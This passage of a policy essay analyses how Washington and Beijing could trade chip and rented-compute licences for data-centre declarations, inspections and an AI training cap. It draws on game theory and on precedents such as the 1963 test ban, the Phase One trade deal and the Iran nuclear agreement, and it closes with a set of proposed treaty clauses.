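Unlike the players in the game, governments can retaliate on a smaller scale. If a control does 100 units of harm and each reply does two-thirds as much as the move before it, the sequence runs 100, 67, 44 and so on, and the total harm approaches 300. With replies of equal size, the total would keep growing. China's listing of ten American firms in June 2026 was a limited reply of this sort. A government that knows it made the original mistake can end the dispute sooner by accepting the reply without answering it.

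*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* studies players who move in turn, as governments usually do. It finds that success depends on returning to cooperation quickly after a mistake without letting defectors take advantage. The winning rule punishes a defection once and then offers to cooperate again.

These results offer guidance but do not predict how an exchange will go. Sigmund told Discover that very few real interactions reduce to the prisoner's dilemma. Chip rules and mineral licences vary in scope, and Congress and the Dutch government can act independently.

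### Osgood's method

Tit for tat keeps cooperation going once both sides have started. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, studied how to start it. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), the Harvard Crimson's report of his talk to a student disarmament group, quotes him saying that every Cold War move produced a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image". Each hostile step confirmed the other side's picture of an enemy, and negotiations seemed futile. But Osgood thought each side could also answer conciliatory moves in kind. He pointed to early 1961, when Moscow released the crew of an American spy plane and President John F. Kennedy repeated that flights by U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union had ended.

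Osgood called his method graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a conciliatory step, takes it, and invites the rival to respond however it likes. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger security but clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds, the next step can be bigger.

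In *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998), Bunn and Holloway compared this method with tit for tat and with conditional reciprocity, in which a government offers a step only if the rival takes a specified one in return.

| | Osgood's method | Tit for tat | Conditional reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | States the step and its purpose | None needed | States the step and its price |
| What the rival should do | Anything comparable | Match the step, though nobody asks | The named step |
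| If the rival does nothing | Take several more steps | Wait | Withdraw the offer |

Bunn and Holloway cite statistical studies that found Osgood's method much more effective than tit for tat, because a single friendly act with no request attached seldom overcame inertia in the rival's bureaucracy. In their own review of American and Soviet cases, conditional reciprocity worked best. The review may somewhat overstate how well conditional reciprocity works. In the successful cases, the two governments had usually talked beforehand, so they may have set conditions only when they already knew the other would meet them.

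Between 1953 and 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut his armed forces by more than two million men, and the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as an economic necessity. Beijing could dismiss Washington's repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule in the same way.

In the late 1970s President Jimmy Carter wanted a Soviet concession in another field in return for cancelling the neutron bomb, since Moscow had no such weapon to give up. Moscow proposed that both sides renounce the bomb. Washington rejected this as inadequate but never carried out its plan to deploy the bomb in Germany, so it got nothing in return. An American offer on chips faces the same difficulty because China has no equivalent control to lift, so Washington has to name the return it wants before it acts.

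### The test ban of 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also announced high-level talks in Moscow on a comprehensive test ban, as the U.S. State Department's *328. Editorial Note* records. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech* says that he kept his plans from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment, in case they tried to stop him. He had good reason, but a president who bypasses his agencies leaves them unprepared to carry out what he promises.

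Moscow responded quickly. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and about six weeks after the speech negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty, according to the website Russia Matters. Khrushchev gave up a long-held position by accepting a ban that left out underground tests. In the following months each side announced cuts in military spending and in production of nuclear material for weapons. Moscow withdrew about 20,000 troops from East Germany, and Washington withdrew about 14,000 from West Germany.

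Governments could detect atmospheric explosions from far away, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The ban did not cover underground tests because they would have required inspections, which the two sides had failed to agree on. Neither side could check the other's cuts in spending and nuclear material. Bunn and Holloway note that some of the cuts in nuclear material may have applied only to planned production.

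Matthew Bunn notes in his Belfer Center article that Kennedy knew Osgood's work, and he concludes that the strategy succeeded. Kennedy's speech followed Osgood in its tone, but the testing offer was conditional. Kennedy also gave up little by making it, because both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests late in 1962. The Cuban missile crisis, eight months before the speech, had given both leaders a strong motive to improve relations. The speech probably affected the treaty's timing much more than its content. The thaw ended after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964 and the war in Vietnam grew.

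An earlier pause in nuclear testing had failed. Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests in March 1958, and President Dwight Eisenhower stopped American ones that November. Talks on a treaty stalled over inspections. Moscow resumed testing in 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and cited France's tests as justification. The pause rested on an informal understanding, and a third country could disrupt it, much as new Dutch or Japanese controls could disrupt a freeze between Washington and Beijing.

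### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which were shorter-range weapons meant for battlefields and ships, and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar measures. Bush announced more on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin responded for Russia the next day. Koch (2018) calculates in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994. Koch adds that the United States required a Soviet response only for its proposals on talks and on a formal treaty, which became START II. It carried out its other measures without waiting for a response.

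According to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, the withdrawals covered perhaps 17,000 weapons and were the deepest cuts in nuclear arsenals to date. They rested on political promises with no legal force and no verification. Nobody outside Russia could establish how many weapons Moscow destroyed, and American officials have since accused it of breaking some of its promises.

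The lack of verification mattered little because neither side had much to gain by cheating. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments wanted Soviet weapons out of unstable places, and Bush had little use for many of the American ones. Unverified steps are therefore suitable when each side would be content to take them anyway. A cap on AI training is different because a government could gain a great deal by secretly exceeding it.

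American officials told their allies and Moscow only hours before Bush spoke, which left no time for detailed consultation. They could do this because the weapons were American, but they could not treat the Dutch government this way over lithography machines.

### Choosing an order

Dividing an exchange into stages makes cheating less attractive. Suppose each side values the other's whole concession at 60 and its own at 40. If they exchange everything at once, each gains 20, but a side that takes the other's concession and withholds its own gains 60. If they divide the exchange into ten equal stages, each side gains 2 per honest stage. A side that cheats gains 6 once, and the exchange then ends. Cheating is the better choice only when fewer than two further stages remain.

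A known last stage is dangerous because both sides can see when cheating will become worthwhile. Negotiators can avoid setting one by agreeing to annual licences that are renewed only if inspections continue.

Within a stage, both sides should act at the same time where they can. The suspensions agreed at Busan worked this way, and so could an exchange of lists. Licences and inspections take longer, so one side has to go first.

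Washington should usually go first, since it has more steps it can take back. It can cancel a licence to rent compute in days, whereas Beijing cannot take back a list of its data centres once it has shared it. But Washington has already loosened controls on the H200 without getting any limit on AI in return, and Congress would be reluctant to go first again. The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis suggests a compromise, in which the two sides agree on both steps in advance but take them at different times. Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba after Robert Kennedy privately promised that American missiles would leave Turkey later. Washington insisted on keeping its half secret, which would be much harder with export licences because the companies that receive them would know.

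Each government should take reversible steps first, so that it learns how the other behaves before risking anything permanent.

Negotiators also have to choose between a single package and separate negotiations. A single package lets the governments trade different kinds of concessions, which a deal exchanging chips for AI limits requires. But it also means that a dispute over soybeans could halt data centre inspections. The two governments could negotiate rented compute and AI limits together, and handle tariffs, farm goods and most mineral questions separately. This would extend the separation that Zhao describes and prevent either side from trading aircraft orders for an AI concession. Channels for reporting accidents should stay outside both negotiations, because the governments need them most when bargaining fails.

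The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban also divided their subject in a useful way. They wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on underground ones, so they signed a treaty banning the rest.

### An illustrative exchange in four steps

The quantities below are invented for illustration, though their scale follows published estimates of Chinese compute.

| Step | Value to Washington | Value to Beijing | Proof | Way back |
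|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new controls | Steady supply of minerals | No surprise chip rules | Published rules and licence statistics | Either side ends it with 60 days' notice |
| Declarations of large data centres | A map of China's compute | Rented compute continues at its old level | Satellite images and power records | Licences lapse, but each side keeps the lists |
| Inspections for licences | Checked counts of chips | More rented compute, and visits to American sites | Inspectors' counts | Licences stop, but trained models remain |
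| Cap for wider access | A ceiling on Chinese training runs | The same ceiling for American companies, and enough compute to approach it | Checks on what the chips are doing | Both resume larger runs, but a lost lead may not return |

**A freeze on new controls.** For six months, neither government would impose new controls on chips, chipmaking tools, rented compute or the minerals that go into them. An office close to each leader would check every draft rule before an agency issued it. These steps would put the implicit promise of June 2025 in writing and prevent the most likely kind of mistake. Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Florida in December, so they could announce the freeze before the truce starts to expire on 10 January.

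Washington would give up more than Beijing under the freeze, because Chinese companies could find new gaps in the chip rules and BIS could not close them. The freeze should therefore exempt action against named smugglers. BIS could also get around the freeze by sending private letters to companies, and either side could do so by processing licences slowly. The two governments should exchange monthly figures on how many licence applications they decided and how long the decisions took. CSIS proposes talks on how each country lists companies, checks end users and applies its rules abroad, and the freeze would give officials time to hold them.

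Congress may still impose new chip controls during the freeze, perhaps through the annual defence bill, and no president can promise that it won't. Congress has intervened in such exchanges before, though to impose restraint. In 1985 the Reagan administration answered a Soviet pause in testing anti-satellite weapons with a test of its own, and in 1986 Congress cut off money for further tests on condition that the Soviet pause continued. American negotiators should tell Beijing in advance which bills are likely to pass, so that it does not mistake a vote in Congress for a broken promise.

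**Declarations of large data centres.** On an agreed day, the two governments would exchange lists of every site with more than about 10,000 H100-class chips. Washington would then license each Chinese company with listed sites to keep renting as much compute as it did before the November rule. Beijing would reveal more than Washington, so it could reduce its risk by declaring only locations and power supply at first and adding chip counts once the licences arrived.

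The November rule's deadline of 17 February is too soon for careful declarations, so Washington could issue temporary licences to cover the gap. If satellite images then showed a large site missing from the list, the proportionate reply would be to ask about it and withhold only that company's licence.

Each side would open a few declared sites every quarter to inspectors, who would count the chips. After each round, Washington would license Chinese companies to rent another 50,000 H100-equivalents for a year. That is about 5 per cent of what the Institute for Progress estimates they rent now, so four rounds would add about a fifth. Beijing would gain computing power it could not otherwise get, and each batch would be small enough for Washington to risk.

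The United States would have to promise before the first round not to use the counts to prosecute smugglers. If Beijing refused a visit, Washington would withhold the next batch but leave earlier batches in place until they expired. A misunderstanding over one visit would then mean losing one quarter's growth.

Both governments would forbid training runs above 10^27 operations, the highest threshold for a ban among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. In return, Washington would license Chinese companies to rent enough compute to approach that cap. About 370,000 H100-class chips running for 90 days would be enough, which is more than a third of the number Chinese companies are thought to rent now.

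A high ceiling is easier to check than a low one, but it permits more dangerous models. A single site with fewer than 370,000 such chips could not reach the high ceiling in 90 days. At a site with a million, inspectors would have to account for about 63 per cent of the computing to rule out a forbidden run, compared with more than 99 per cent for a ceiling of 10^25. They would still need to watch for developers who trained one model across several sites or for longer than 90 days.

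Washington would risk the most here, because Chinese companies would keep any model they had trained if the agreement collapsed. It should not offer the wider access until inspectors have shown at several sites that they can tell training from other work. Until then, the two governments could continue the quarterly inspections and renew the licences each year.

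## Writing terms that outlast the first dispute

Beijing could let inspectors count its chips, receive licences in return, and then face a new American chip rule a month later. Washington could license the compute, and Beijing could cancel the next inspection after Chinese companies had trained their models. Each side fears that the other will accept its concession and then renew the pressure. Political scientists call this a commitment problem because neither government can bind its own future conduct, even when both would be better off if they could.

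Doubt about whether a bargain will last can be enough to end it, even when both sides want it. Suppose an exchange is worth 20 a year to each side, and a side that cheats gains 60 once and ends the exchange. If both sides think the exchange has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, staying honest is worth 20 / (1 − 0.9), or 200, which is far more than cheating would gain. At 50 per cent, staying honest is worth only 40, so cheating is the better choice. The two options are worth the same when the chance is two in three.

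In an influential 1995 article on the causes of war, the political scientist James Fearon argued that promises are hardest to believe when power is shifting, because the side that grows stronger will want better terms. AI could shift power toward either China or the United States. Beijing would no longer need rented compute if Huawei caught up with Nvidia, and would have less reason to admit inspectors, while Washington would have less reason to respect a shared cap if an American company made a sudden leap.

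### Phase One: promises that were easy to count

On 15 January 2020 Washington and Beijing signed the Phase One trade agreement after almost two years of rising tariffs. Washington halved a 15 per cent tariff on about $120 billion of Chinese goods and dropped a planned tariff on about $160 billion more, but kept a 25 per cent tariff on another $250 billion. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 combined than it would have at its 2017 level.

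Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked the purchases month by month. Two years at the 2017 level would have come to $302 billion, and the extra $200 billion brought the target to about $502 billion. China bought about $289 billion, or 57 per cent of the target, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion.

| Category | Extra purchases promised, 2020–21 | Share of the full target that China bought |
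|---|---|---|
| Manufactured goods | $77.7 billion | 59 per cent |
| Energy | $52.4 billion | 37 per cent |
| Services | $37.9 billion | 52 per cent |
| Farm goods | $32.0 billion | 83 per cent |
| Total | $200 billion | 57 per cent |

Beijing was only partly to blame. The pandemic stopped Chinese tourists and many students from travelling, and Boeing could not deliver its grounded 737 MAX. The targets were also implausible, since the 2021 figure was 82 per cent above the 2017 level and both governments kept most of their tariffs.

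The enforcement clause left disputes to the two governments alone. A complaint went first to an office in the accused government, then to deputy ministers, and then to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they failed to agree, the complaining side could suspend an obligation or take a remedial measure "in a proportionate way that it considers appropriate". The accused side could not retaliate if it thought the other had acted in good faith. If it thought the other had acted in bad faith, its only remedy was to withdraw from the whole agreement.

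Neither the Trump nor the Biden administration used this procedure to punish the shortfall. Using it would have risked the chapters on intellectual property and market access, which China was partly carrying out. In October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended, the Trade Representative opened an investigation into China's compliance. Trump was due to meet Xi in Busan six days later, so the investigation looked more like preparation for the summit than enforcement.

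Phase One also left out export controls. Four months after the signing, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. Beijing protested but stayed in the agreement. It had fewer ways to retaliate then, because it had not yet passed its export control law or required export licences for rare earths. Leaving export controls out of an agreement would be much more dangerous now.

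Phase One is good evidence that a limit both sides can measure will still fail if the penalty is too drastic to use. It is weaker evidence of whether China would keep an AI limit. A government can miss a purchase target because nobody wants the goods, but it can keep a cap on training just by stopping its companies. Breaking a training cap is also harder to remedy, because China could buy the missing soybeans later, but nobody can undo a forbidden training run.

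### Iran: inspected limits in return for economic relief

The closest precedent for easing economic restrictions in exchange for technical limits is the nuclear agreement Iran reached on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and American officials thought it could make enough material for a bomb in two to three months. The limits were meant to extend that time to a year.

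| What the agreement covered | Limit | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent (a bomb needs about 90) | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms | 15 years |
| Centrifuge production | Continuous monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium mines and mills | Continuous monitoring | 25 years |

Iran had to act first. It shipped out or diluted about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, removed two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016. The UN, the European Union and the United States lifted or suspended most nuclear sanctions the same day. The UN's arms embargo was to end in 2020 and its missile restrictions in 2023.

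Under the snapback clause, any party could tell the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to perform. The sanctions on Iran would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto usually blocks sanctions, but here a single permanent member could restore them by vetoing that vote, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

The drafters had planned for Iranian cheating, but the United States left the agreement first. Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and its allied militias. Washington gave foreign companies 90 or 180 days to leave Iran or face American penalties. European governments wanted to keep the agreement but could not persuade their banks and companies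 to stay in Iran. The French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project there.

Iran kept within the limits for another year, then exceeded them in steps, and by April 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In August 2020 Washington tried to trigger the snapback. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected, mostly because the United States had already left. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it expired, and UN sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the result as legally void.

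By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, in June 2025, and they attacked again from 28 February 2026. A preliminary deal followed in June 2026, a 14-point memorandum according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Within days the parties disagreed about when inspections would begin. The head of the IAEA indicated that his staff would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

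IAEA inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in November 2026, when the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring under threat of attack (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Iran's ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the gap in inspections reverses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

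### What the Iran agreement supports

In the Iran nuclear deal, inspected technical limits worked for as long as both sides received what they had been promised. The snapback restored the sanctions, but it could not restore the limits or the inspections. Former officials quoted in Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* expect that accounting for Iran's uranium after such a long gap in inspections will be very hard. An AI agreement would have the same problem if inspectors lost sight of a country's chips for a year, which is a strong reason to let inspections continue when export licences stop.

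The Iran nuclear deal's deadlines would be too slow for AI. Iran could delay a visit to a suspicious site for up to 24 days, which the drafters accepted because uranium particles can persist for years. An operator can wipe a computer log in minutes, so inspectors would need tamper-proof records made in advance. Renewing sanctions could take 35 days of consultation and 30 more at the Security Council. If a company with 370,000 H100-class chips began a 90-day run to 10^27 operations when consultations started, it would be almost three-quarters done by the end of that process.

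The comparison with AI fails in other ways. Only Iran accepted limits, and it was far weaker than the governments it negotiated with, whereas a cap on training would bind Washington too. A kilogram of enriched uranium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, but the same cap on compute permits more capable models every year. Chinese officials will also have noticed that inspectors had been visiting the sites bombed in 2025. They may well ask for a promise not to attack declared data centres, including by cyberattack. India and Pakistan made such a promise about nuclear sites in 1988 and have exchanged lists of those sites every year since 1992.

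### The truce by the same standard

The Busan truce has no inspections and needs none, but it shares the other weaknesses of both agreements. It first ran for a year and was then extended for two months. China's commerce ministry announced the latest extension in a short statement that gave only the new date, according to Business Standard. Short terms do little harm to a deal made of suspended rules, because either government can bring its rule back in a day. But they would ruin an exchange of licences for inspections, because a company has to plan its computing and a government has to decide whether to reveal secrets it cannot take back.

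The two governments have never published a joint text or an agreed list of what counts as a new control. On 9 November 2026, Chinese experts quoted by Ma urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. A week later BIS released its rule on rented compute, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Beijing's protest also asked for talks. Without a shared text, nobody outside the two governments can judge whether the rule broke a promise.

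Beijing nevertheless kept the truce going. A vague agreement can therefore survive a dispute, but that depends heavily on whether both leaders want it to. Dennis Wilder, the former CIA official, told The Straits Times that China took comfort from Trump's public support for Nvidia's Jensen Huang, because it showed that Trump believes in selling technology to China whatever others in Washington want.

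### Who can bind whom

An American president can order BIS to issue or withhold a licence, but cannot bind the next president without Congress. Trump's term ends in January 2029. A treaty would be more durable, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Senate never approved SALT II. The rules that upset Beijing after each round of talks in 2025 also suggest that a president cannot count on controlling his own agencies.

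Xi faces no election, and The Straits Times expects him to win a fourth term at the 2027 party congress, so his promise may well outlast an American one. The officials who carry it out are less secure. On 24 November investigators opened a case against a Politburo member, the fourth in the current round of purges. Chinese ministries can also undercut one another's promises. In 2025 the internet regulator questioned the H20's safety weeks after Beijing had won the right to buy it. An inspection agreement signed only by the commerce ministry might therefore mean little to the security services that guard a data centre.

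Outsiders would also find a Chinese breach harder to detect than an American one. An American company that lost a licence could complain to a newspaper, a court or a senator, and Beijing would hear about it. A Chinese company under quiet instructions would probably stay silent.

Companies determine whether economic relief has any effect, as Total's departure from Iran showed. They can also help verify a limit. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States must adopt software that can track its processors for audits by the American government. But Nvidia could drop the requirement if its interests changed, and Beijing is unlikely to trust a tool built for American auditors.

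| Who promises | What they can deliver | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Licences and suspensions | A successor, or an act of Congress |
| BIS | Rules, letters and the speed of licensing | The White House, or Congress |
| Congress | Controls that a president cannot lift alone | A later Congress |
| Xi Jinping | Orders to every ministry | A change of mind, which outsiders may not see |
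| China's commerce ministry | Mineral licences | Other ministries |
| Dutch and Japanese governments | Licences for chipmaking tools | New cabinets, or Chinese and American pressure |
| Companies | Sales, servicing and records | Profit, lawsuits, or fear of penalties |

### Laws that help a bargain and laws that prevent one

A statute outlasts a president's order, but whether it helps a negotiator depends on what it lets the president do.

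The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a new power without requiring BIS to use it. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that BIS could control remote access to American technology when use of that technology could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. An earlier version died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). This one went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

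BIS has already restricted rented compute indirectly, without the act. The November rule controls the shipment of chips to a data centre that serves Chinese companies, not the renting itself. A data centre that already has all the chips it needs might ignore the 90-day deadline, since the threat is only to future shipments. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the act would put BIS's authority over cloud compute beyond doubt, though it finds the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow.

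The act would make rented compute a better offer in negotiations, because Beijing would have less hope of evading the control or seeing it collapse, and the president could still license as much compute as an agreement required. The Carnegie Endowment reports that industry groups and foreign governments are wary of such a broad power. Their worry is reasonable, because BIS could also use it against customers in countries that are not involved in the dispute.

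Some provisions of the three bills that Congress may add to the annual defence bill would take choices away from the president. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If the bill became law this month, no president could offer China Blackwells before the middle of 2028. If the 30-day review also covered rented compute, Congress would have four chances a year to stop a quarterly exchange.

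The ban would at least stop Beijing from waiting for Trump to relax the controls as a favour to Nvidia. But a Chinese official who saw Congress block one licence would have little reason to open another data centre.

Support for the bills is broad and has grown quickly. Tim Scott first publicly signaled his support in December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, supports all three, and she and other leading Democrats had pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi during the September summit (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). A Democratic president in 2029 might therefore be no friendlier to an agreement.

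Congress could instead write the conditions for relief into the law. The 1974 act containing the Jackson-Vanik amendment let presidents waive its restrictions year by year, and China traded under such waivers for two decades. A law on rented compute should make relief depend on a factual test, such as whether inspectors had visited every site they asked to see. Under the American law on the Iran agreement, the president was to certify every 90 days both that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was "appropriate and proportionate". In October 2017 Trump refused on the second ground, while inspectors were still reporting compliance.

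The Iran agreement also shows the risk of proceeding without Congress. In September 2015, 58 of 100 senators opposed it, two short of what was needed to force a vote on blocking it. Earlier that year 47 Republican senators, led by Tom Cotton, had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". The next president, Donald Trump, withdrew from it in 2018.

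### Drafting the clauses

The baseline date determines which controls the agreement accepts as existing. If negotiators set a future date, both agencies will hurry to issue rules before it. A past date avoids this, but the two governments will disagree about whether it should fall before or after the November rule. The easiest solution is 30 November 2026, which treats the rule as existing. Beijing's compensation would be the promised licences for rented compute.

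Negotiators could define a new control by its effect, as any measure that forbids, or requires a licence for, a transaction that was lawful without one on the baseline date. The affiliates rule would have met this test. So would the November rule, because it required licences for chips going to five more countries, even though BIS called it a logical extension of older controls. China's June 2026 listing of American firms would also count. It is less clear whether the guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips would, because BIS claimed only to be explaining what was already illegal. A dispute body would need to decide such cases. The test does not cover slow licensing, so the agreement would need a separate limit on average processing times.

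New laws are the most awkward case. Beijing will count them as American measures, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that it denounced the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill as early as July. Since no president can rule out such laws, the agreement could say that a new law entitles the other side to withhold a concession of similar value but does not count as a breach.

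A notice period would prevent surprises like the November rule, but it would also give buyers time to stockpile. Negotiators could limit this by capping shipments during the notice period at their recent monthly average.

Neither government is likely to let outsiders rule on its national security, but a dispute body could still establish facts, such as how many chips inspectors counted or when an agency issued a letter. Washington and Moscow set up a private commission of this kind after the 1972 missile agreements. It helped settle some complaints but could not settle the argument over a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which Moscow did not admit was a violation until 1989. An AI body should report within about two weeks, since a training run may last only three months.

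An agreement signed in early 2027 should run past January 2029, so that a new American president inherits inspections already under way and some evidence of whether they work. The parties should revise its numerical limits during that term, because better algorithms will make any compute cap less effective within a year or two. Critics of the Iran nuclear agreement cited its expiry dates as a reason to leave, and automatic renewal would weaken that objection.

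Only a government that is keeping its own commitments should be able to use a snapback. The Security Council rejected Washington's attempt to use one in 2020 on that principle, and Beijing could hardly object to the rule because it took the same position then.

| Clause | What it could provide | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline date | Controls in force on 30 November 2026 count as existing | A rush to create new controls before signing |
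| Definition of a new control | Any measure that newly restricts a lawful transaction, with exemptions for named smugglers | One side's "clarification" being the other's broken promise, as in May 2025 |
| Notice period | 60 days, with shipments held to their recent average | A rule issued days before a summit |
| Proportionate response | Withhold the next batch of licences or one company's licence | A penalty so drastic that nobody uses it, as in Phase One |
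| Dispute body | A joint commission that reports on facts within two weeks | A dispute that outlasts the training run it concerns |
| Allied coverage | Dutch and Japanese consent in advance, and no retaliation against either country | Third countries punished for a bargain they did not make, as in the Nexperia affair |
| Duration | At least three years, renewed automatically, with caps revised every year | Two-month extensions, and a cap that better algorithms have overtaken |
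| Snapback | New licences stop at once, while inspections and the incident channel continue | Sanctions that return after the inspectors have gone, as in Iran |
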